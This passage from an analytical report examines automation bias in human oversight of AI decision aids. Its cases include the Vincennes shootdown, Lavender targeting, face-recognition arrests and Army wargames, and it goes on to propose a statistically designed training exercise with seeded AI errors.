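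Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested that "scenario fulfillment" might explain the reports, since someone who is sure an attack is coming may fail to take in evidence against it. The AutoCAMS students who opened the right reading and misremembered it may have made a similar mistake.

The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of a crew rejecting correct advice. Aegis made no recommendation, and the officers who misled the captain had trusted each other too much. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 identification. Airline-style training in challenging colleagues seems at least as relevant here as training in how far to trust a machine.

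It is uncertain whether correct information would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings and had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian military used. He also thought the crew would have acted in much the same way if the aircraft had not been labelled an F-14. Both men were reviewing the conduct of their own forces.

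The crew's training does not offer a simple explanation either. The Navy had given the ship its highest readiness rating, but the crew missed two exercises designed for the Middle East and part of another because the ship deployed early. They made up some of the training on the way, including an exercise in picking out attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic. The officer at one important air-defence post had not finished qualifying for it. The inquiry cannot establish whether completing the missed exercises would have changed the outcome.

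The crew of another American ship, USS Sides, saw the same IFF signal and the same climb. But Sides was about 18 nautical miles away and was not fighting the gunboats, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of stress.

### Comparing the two services

The contrast Kahn and colleagues draw between the Navy's training and the Army's is less clear than it looks, because the Navy manual they quote dates from 1991 and so cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988.

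Hawley and Mares report that the Navy reconsidered its training after the Vincennes incident and spent more than ten years researching the subject. It concluded that Aegis crews needed to practise adapting to ambiguous situations as a team. The Army guidance that made automatic mode the default dates from 2002. The services may have differed partly because only the Navy had already had such a disaster.

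The 1991 manual also cast doubt on the IFF equipment and instructed crews to assume the worst if time ran short. A crew that followed this advice exactly would have endangered an airliner with a broken IFF transmitter.

The Navy does not teach its people to distrust automation in general. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that F/A-18 pilots learn to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot who intervenes makes a crash more likely, so a pilot who often overrode the computer during launches would be badly trained. The flight manual tells pilots to monitor the launch closely but stay "out of the loop".

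*Machine Failing* (2024) puts less weight on the operators' role and traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootings to how the armed forces acquire and develop software. It makes the same argument about the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten people. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. Crowe's review of the Vincennes shooting partly supports this argument, since it recommended better displays, including a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

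The accounts are compatible, because a badly designed display makes an error more likely and a well-trained operator may still catch it. They differ over where to spend money first. The accidents don't show which priority is right, because the Army changed its training, equipment and command arrangements at the same time.

A more basic flaw in accident records as evidence about training is that inquiries begin only after something goes wrong. The records may therefore omit crews that rightly doubted an incorrect label, as well as crews that wrongly doubted a correct one but caused no accident because the missile missed. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot nearly hit friendly aircraft in 1991. If crews prevented those shootings, the official accident record doesn't show it. Nobody can compare how well the two services' crews told correct labels from incorrect ones without knowing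 how many of each the crews received.

### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

The newer targeting systems process far more intelligence than Patriot or Aegis, but outsiders know much less about how people use them. One dispute about the war in Gaza is how long Israeli officers spent reviewing people whom a system called Lavender had marked as suspected militants. In *'Lavender'* (2024), the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. Its anonymous sources said the main check for junior suspects was whether the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

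The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that such systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. Both descriptions could be partly true, since officers under pressure may not carry out the full examination that a written procedure requires. Logs of how long each review took and what the officer opened would help settle the matter, but the military has not published them.

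An officer might already know the case, so a short review does not prove automation bias. But checking a person's sex could not reveal that the system had mistaken a male civilian for a militant. The sources also said that the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to examine the reasons behind each entry. If so, the problem lay mainly in the orders, and commanders had not given officers time to apply what a course in scepticism would have taught them.

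Shereshevsky argues that writers on military AI often assume, without evidence, that officers defer to its recommendations. The Israeli experiment he helped to run found no such deference, though its participants were not working through long lists of targets in wartime. He is more worried about the number of targets AI can produce. In his example, human analysts might find 100 targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. At that rate, the system would find more than 180 times as many in a year, and an armed force that did not add reviewers would have to drastically cut the time spent on each target or leave most of them alone.

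The same uncertainty surrounds the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies the Maven targeting system US forces used in the campaign, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had released no findings by late November.

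These explanations would call for different remedies. If an officer accepted a wrong recommendation without looking at the available evidence, better training might have helped. If every source the officer could consult was out of date, even a careful check would have supported the wrong recommendation. If a superior ignored a warning, the failure was in the chain of command. Until the Pentagon publishes what the officers saw, Minab cannot be used as evidence for or against any kind of training.

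### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

A fault in a child-welfare system produced a record that is better because it covers routine decisions, not just disasters. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. A tool gives them a risk score based on government records. For some time, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores in some cases, and the screeners did not know.

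In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been. They found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Distrust alone would not produce this pattern, so the screeners seem to have had some ability to tell correct scores from wrong ones. They could check a score against the caller's account and the family's records. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had only the image, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had little beyond a radar track and a missing reply.

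The study does not show that training produced this ability, because the researchers did not compare screeners who had learned about the tool's errors with screeners who had not. Job experience, access to other evidence and the freedom to disagree could each explain the result. The experiment by Kawakami and colleagues, in which newcomers practised on similar cases, is more direct evidence about training.

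"Wrong" here also means only that the tool displayed a different score from the one it would have calculated without the fault. A screener who overrode a faulty score may still have made the wrong decision about the family.

### Police and face recognition

Face-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a large collection of photographs and suggests possible matches. Police officers can then look for other evidence, such as where the matched person was at the time of the crime. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes what happened when officers apparently did not look for such evidence.

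In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps at home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Face-recognition software had picked her out. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. The software's manufacturer said police must corroborate a match independently. The police in West Fargo admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on another agency's use of AI, and said they had changed their AI policies.

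Vagle cites similar cases from New York and Orlando. An investigation before Lipps's arrest would have found that she was elsewhere. A second officer who only compared the two faces might have agreed with the software, because people it wrongly matches can look alike. Training officers to examine faces more carefully may therefore be less useful than teaching them to seek other kinds of evidence and refusing a warrant until they have it.

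Wrongful arrests, like military accidents, come to light because a check failed, so they do not show how often officers reject bad matches. A London trial of live face recognition, in which cameras scanned passers-by and alerted officers when a face resembled someone on a watchlist, provides some figures. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of the deployments and analysed 42 matches for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*.

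| What happened to the match | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected it as not credible | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and the match was right | 8 |

Officers overrode the software in 38% of cases, but nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped were not the person on the watchlist, so the override rate alone does not establish healthy scepticism. Even if all 16 rejected matches were wrong, officers still acted on 14 of the 30 wrong matches, excluding the four people they lost track of. Nobody established whether the rejected matches were wrong, so the trial cannot show how often officers let a wanted person go or how well they told good matches from bad.

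Whether the officers accepted too many matches also depends on what happened after they accepted one. With eight correct stops for every 14 wrong ones, stopping people was worthwhile only if missing a wanted person was at least 1.75 times as bad as stopping the wrong person. Stops with that error rate may be reasonable if they involve only a short conversation and an identity check. The same error rate would be a very poor basis for an arrest like that of Lipps, who spent months in jail because of a wrong match.

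## Military exercises in use and how to test them

Armed forces already use AI in their courses and wargames. Published accounts mostly describe officers learning to get useful work out of an AI system. Officers sometimes correct the system's mistakes too, but none of the accounts reports how many they caught and how many they missed.

The number of users is growing quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that the Maven Smart System had 20,000 active users in 2025, and that every US combatant command had licences for it by early 2026. Their main recommendations to the Pentagon concern data access, software development and deployment in real operations, where they expect a community of experienced users to grow. Experience alone may not be enough for users to catch bad recommendations, because even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment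 got most images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

### Wargames at the Army's staff college

Thirty-two officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College fought a simulated campaign in the Indo-Pacific on 12 November 2025. A language model worked out the result of each move, which players in a traditional wargame do themselves with maps, tables and dice. The officers entered their units' tasks and locations, and the model returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, new positions, fuel stocks and questions the commander should ask.

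In the Small Wars Journal article *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, instructors and students describe the results of an exercise they took part in. Officers using AI completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams without it completed one or two. The officers with AI also identified 40% more risks and possible developments. On the sixth turn, the model detected a fuel shortage that the officers planning supplies had missed.

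The officers also corrected the model, adjusting its estimates of losses when these looked too optimistic and making the enemy more lethal when the model underestimated missile attacks. Hauck (2026) reports in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* that they had prepared with two hours of instruction on the basics of using AI, writing prompts and overriding outputs.

The wargame therefore gave officers some practice in catching errors, but only those the model happened to make. The organisers do not report how many errors it made, how many the officers missed or how often they "corrected" something that was right. The officers spent 60 to 90 seconds checking each reply together. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, so they had time to check only selected points.

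The comparison with teams working without AI is also weak evidence, because the organisers do not say that officers were assigned to teams at random, and the people who built the system also judged it. The organisers still want AI-enabled wargames to become the default in the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year. A second article, Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026), presents the college's work as a "concrete blueprint" for using language models in staff wargames. In *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, Delaporte (2026) cites the November wargame as evidence that AI widens the range of options planners explore, but warns that less experienced users may become dependent on it.

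Instructors could easily turn this wargame into a test of judgement. The model worked from tables that gave a missile a 10% to 38% chance of destroying its target. An instructor could alter a few of the model's replies to use 60% instead and count how many the officers notice.

### Other courses and exercises

The clearest published case of officers following bad AI advice in a wargame comes from the US Army War College. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game in July 2025 in which one team could use Donovan, a system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged its use at first, but as soon as they permitted it, the team asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but needed more resources than the team had. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, yet one of them still deferred to the system: "The machine said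 it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

In another exercise that month, student strategists wrote a US policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. None of them considered Taiwan. Neither the scenario nor their papers had mentioned it, and the AI never raised it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent, but a single exercise with one model cannot support such a broad claim.

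Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Nobody had planted the faulty plan, and no other team received the same plan from a human adviser, so the game cannot show whether the AI's involvement made the team more attached to the plan. Their advice is still practical: planners should think about a problem before consulting AI, and instructors should show planners how a model fails before they use it in operations.

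At West Point, every first-year cadet from the Class of 2029 onwards takes AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI. In CY305, another compulsory course, cadets work on projects with generative AI. West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* emphasises creativity, productivity and confidence, alongside critical thinking and ethics, but reports no measure of how cadets respond to wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets made fewer errors than the public, but those cadets answered in May 2025, before the Class of 2029 arrived, so AI105 cannot explain the difference.

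*Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes a West Point student project that explored software for scoring the ethics of tactical decisions made with autonomous weapons. The software assesses judgement, but using a weapon responsibly is a different skill from recognising wrong advice.

Other exercises mainly test the technology. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes how allied forces tried out decision aids during Exercise Talisman Sabre in 2025. The War College has also used AI to write responses to students' moves in a revival of a 19th-century Prussian wargame. According to the college's journal, *War Room*, the teaching staff considered it a success.

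### What research bodies recommend

The most specific proposals come from *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It considers how commanders can use decision aids while limiting the risks. The report recommends that armed forces train people thoroughly in what each aid can and cannot do, formally examine those involved in lethal operations, and regularly recertify units. It also recommends appointing officers to record AI faults and users' mistakes.

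These proposals are based on a review of proposed uses and an analysis of where AI tends to fail, not on trials of training. The call for examinations is still useful, because an examiner has to decide what counts as a pass.

*AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a 2025 report from the Australian National University, concerns political and military leaders deciding whether to go to war. In it, Erskine collects recommendations from more than 20 researchers. Several call for better AI literacy, and Erskine wants leaders to learn that an AI aid's outputs are "data-driven guesses". Yee-Kuang Heng proposes a "challenge function", which would make questioning AI-enabled analysis part of an organisation's routine. Neil Renic suggests virtual-reality exercises to test how much leaders can speed up a decision before its quality suffers.

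The project drew on two workshops, research papers and a discussion with Australian officials. Its main data on officers come from Lushenko's survey of trust, which did not test training. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also recommends comprehensive training for operators, commanders and technical staff. Experts at these bodies agree that training is sensible, but their agreement adds little evidence about which training works.

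Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that the Army must produce its own evidence, because civilian studies do not reproduce the danger, exhaustion and poor communications of combat. Hay proposes experiments at combat training centres that vary stress, fatigue and the way a decision aid presents its advice.

*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) explains how wargames could provide such evidence. Researchers would simplify a game so that players could repeat it dozens or hundreds of times, with and without an AI aid. A large wargame that runs once may teach its players a lot, but researchers cannot use it to separate the effect of the aid from the effects of the scenario and the players.

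### An exercise in catching errors

Suppose an air-defence school wants officers to practise judging the labels an AI aid gives to radar tracks. Each officer handles 60 simulated tracks, and the aid mislabels six of them. Nobody has tested this exact exercise, and some parts of it have better evidence than others.

The instructor begins by explaining the aid's known limits, for example that the software sometimes mistakes a descending aircraft for a missile, or that a missing IFF reply may mean broken equipment. CSET's analysis suggests further points to cover, such as predictions about what an enemy will do and conditions that differ from the aid's training data.

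For each track, officers then write down their own label, their confidence in it and the evidence they used. The aid's label appears only after they have done this. This order seems likely to protect officers from wrong advice, but the evidence is mixed.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested it in two online experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also gave a rating, which was correct in the first two cases and the opposite of what the witnesses suggested in the third. Half of the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's rating, and the other half afterwards.

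In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But this advantage had largely disappeared by the time the first group made its final decision. The table shows each group's choices with the wrong rating on the screen.

| Decision with the wrong AI rating on screen | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
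| Right answer | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| "Medium" | 43.2% | 46.1% |
| The AI's answer | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Chance could explain the remaining difference in right answers. Few people adopted the AI's answer outright, but many moved towards the middle. In the second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of which had a wrong AI rating. Of those who judged first, 31.3% gave the right answer in all three of these cases with the wrong rating on the screen, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI's rating first.

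Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, by Green and Chen and by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people did better when they made their own judgement before seeing the AI's. All of these studies tested the order of steps, not a course in which people learn from their mistakes.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) also found that people readily abandon answers they have already given. Its 108 participants answered questions about meals for people with diabetes, saw an AI's suggestion and answered again. When the AI was wrong, 94 of 203 initially right answers became wrong (46%), and when it was right, 200 of 481 initially wrong answers became right (42%). The participants therefore showed almost no ability to tell good suggestions from bad.

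A written first judgement is still useful because it shows the instructor what went wrong. An officer who wrote "friend" and then accepted the aid's false "hostile" label gave up a correct answer, and needs practice in holding to a well-supported judgement. An officer who wrote "hostile" before seeing the aid's label misread the evidence, and needs practice in reading radar tracks.

The six seeded errors should be of several kinds, because in the AutoCAMS experiments practice with one kind of failure did not protect people against another. The instructor might include two false "hostile" labels, two false "friend" labels and two missiles that the aid fails to flag. Officers must be able to detect each error from information available to them, or the exercise will reward lucky guesses. Some correct labels should also look odd at first, so that officers cannot succeed by rejecting everything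 unusual.

Instructors could then add time pressure, starting with several minutes per track and working down to ten seconds, and record when officers can no longer tell correct labels from false ones. This would show commanders how many recommendations an officer can properly review in an hour. Some sessions should involve whole crews. Hay describes NASA experiments in which crews using electronic checklists with automated cues talked less before deciding, and followed wrong cues more often, than crews using paper checklists.

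An officer who overrides the aid must justify the override in a sentence that names the evidence. If accepting a label takes only a click, this rule makes accepting easier than overriding. Agudo and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. An official who changes its estimate needs a second person to validate the change, and officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. The extra step may not be the cause of this low rate, but a fair exercise would also require officers to justify a random sample of their acceptances.

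Asking for reasons does not guarantee better decisions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, accuracy did not improve significantly when the AI asked people reflective questions or when they had to state their own confidence. Each version had only 18 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The written reasons may be most useful after the exercise, when the instructor can compare them with what the evidence showed.

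In the debrief, officers go through their decisions and see a score for both kinds of mistake. The table compares two imaginary officers.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted, out of 54 | 52 | 40 |
| False labels accepted, out of 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Total errors | 5 | 15 |
| Harm if accepting a false label is four times as bad as rejecting a correct one | 14 | 18 |

B caught five of the six false labels but also rejected 14 correct ones, which an instructor who counted only the errors caught would miss. B did better overall only if accepting a false label is more than six times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. Commanders should set the ratio of these harms before the exercise so that officers know what they are aiming for.

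### How often the aid should be wrong

An aid that gets one label in ten wrong would err more often than most equipment worth buying. If the real aid gets one label in 100 wrong and the exercise copies that rate, 55% of officers would see no errors in 60 tracks. Seeing six errors would take an average of 600 tracks, or ten hours at one minute per track.

With a 10% error rate, the same practice fits into an hour, but officers may learn to expect too many errors. For example, a warning sign such as an unusual flight path might make a label equally likely to be right or wrong in the exercise. In service, where errors are much rarer, a label with the same sign would still be right about 92% of the time, so an officer who had learned to reject such labels would nearly always be rejecting good advice.

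A realistic error rate, with the aid almost always right, could also strengthen the automation bias that the exercise is supposed to correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

The simplest response is to tell officers both error rates and explain that the aid will be wrong ten times as often in the exercise as in service because they need the practice. This is honest and needs no extra resources, but officers may adjust too little, as people did in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues.

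Combining short drills that contain many errors with long runs in which the aid makes no mistakes may work better. The drills teach officers what errors look like, and the long runs remind them how rare errors are. The laboratory experiment that retrained people to search for rare targets supports this approach. Some sessions should contain no errors, and officers should know this is possible. Otherwise they will keep searching until they find something to reject.

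Instructors can also adjust exercise scores to reflect the aid's real error rate. Officer A caught three false labels and rejected two correct ones, which looks like a good result. If the aid were wrong ten times in 1,000 labels, an officer rejecting labels at the same rates would catch five false ones and reject about 37 correct ones. Officer A's overrides would be worthwhile only if accepting a false label were more than seven times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. For Officer B, the threshold is about 31 times. Seeing these numbers might persuade officers to demand stronger evidence before overruling a very reliable aid.

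### Testing one officer

Six errors are enough for practice but far too few to certify an officer. An officer who catches three of the six has a measured success rate of 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. For an officer who catches five, it runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. The two intervals overlap so much that the instructor cannot be confident the second officer is better at catching errors.

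If officers catch about half of the AI's errors, an examiner would need about 96 errors to measure that rate to within ten percentage points. If the AI is wrong on one track in ten, that requires 960 tracks. CSET's proposed examinations would therefore have to make errors much more frequent than they are in service, or combine results from many sessions. An examination with frequent errors could measure how well officers tell good advice from bad, but a separate test with few errors would be needed to check whether they also accept enough of the good advice.

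### Testing the course

It is easier to find out whether a course works on average. Suppose officers without the training accept 70% of false labels, and the school hopes to reduce this to 50%. If each officer meets one error in the final test, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / 0.2² ≈ 93.

Here 0.6 is the average of the two acceptance rates and 0.2 is the difference between them. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

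A trial needs fewer officers if each one meets several errors, but how many fewer depends on how consistent each officer is. With six errors each, 16 officers per group would be enough if every decision were independent. If each officer caught either all of the errors or none, each group would still need 93. If the correlation between one officer's decisions were 0.3, a moderate level, each group would need about 39.

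The trial must also be large enough to detect whether training makes officers reject more correct labels. Suppose each officer sees six wrong labels and 54 correct ones. Reducing acceptance of the wrong labels from 70% to 50% prevents 1.2 mistakes per officer, but if the same training lowers acceptance of the correct labels from 95% to 90%, it adds 2.7. To detect that drop, a trial would need about 435 officers in each group if each judged only one correct label. It would need about 51 in each group if each officer judged all 54 and the correlation between answers from the same officer was 0.1.

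The control group should hear the same briefing and spend the same time in the simulator, but with an aid that makes no mistakes. Any difference would then come from practising with errors, not from extra time. Comparison with a third group that continued its normal training would measure the effect of the whole course. The school should assign officers to groups at random. If they train as crews, it should assign whole crews and include many of them, because members of a crew influence one another. The staff college's 32 officers worked in two groups, so a trial of that size would produce little more than two independent results.

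The final test should be held months later, within another exercise and without a reminder to look for AI errors. The aid should be right many times before it is wrong. Its errors should be unfamiliar, to show whether the skill transfers. For instance, the aid could attach a genuine IFF reply to the wrong aircraft, as the Vincennes crew seem to have done.

A large military school could run such a trial. Kahn and colleagues recruited 236 cadets from one West Point course. That would be enough for two groups of 93, even if a fifth dropped out before the delayed test, but not for three groups. To train everyone, an academy could give the exercise to half of its classes in the autumn and the rest in the spring, and test both halves in between.

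### When the model changes

The AI aid may change before the trial ends. Qazi's group used GPT-4o in a 2025 physician trial and ChatGPT-5.1 in its next one, and an armed force that buys commercial models can expect similar changes within months. A new version may correct the faults that officers learned to look for and introduce others. Officers who trained on the old version may then doubt the new one in the wrong places, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

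Language models also differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the information to answer. Officers who have worked with a model that usually declines to answer in such cases may reasonably learn to trust its confident answers. If its replacement guesses more often, the same trust becomes overreliance. Officers who switch from a model that guesses often to one that rarely does may waste time checking answers that are nearly always right.

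Officers can apply the habit of looking for an independent source to any version of the AI, but a list of its typical errors may need rewriting after each update. The fault records that CSET recommends could supply new examples for both the briefing and the exercise. Before a new version enters service, the school could run it on the existing 60 tracks and some new ones, compare its mistakes with those of the old version and tell officers what has changed.

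The delayed test could reuse the old version to check whether officers remember what they learned, or use the new one to check whether their skill transfers. A trial with enough participants could randomly assign half of each group to each version.
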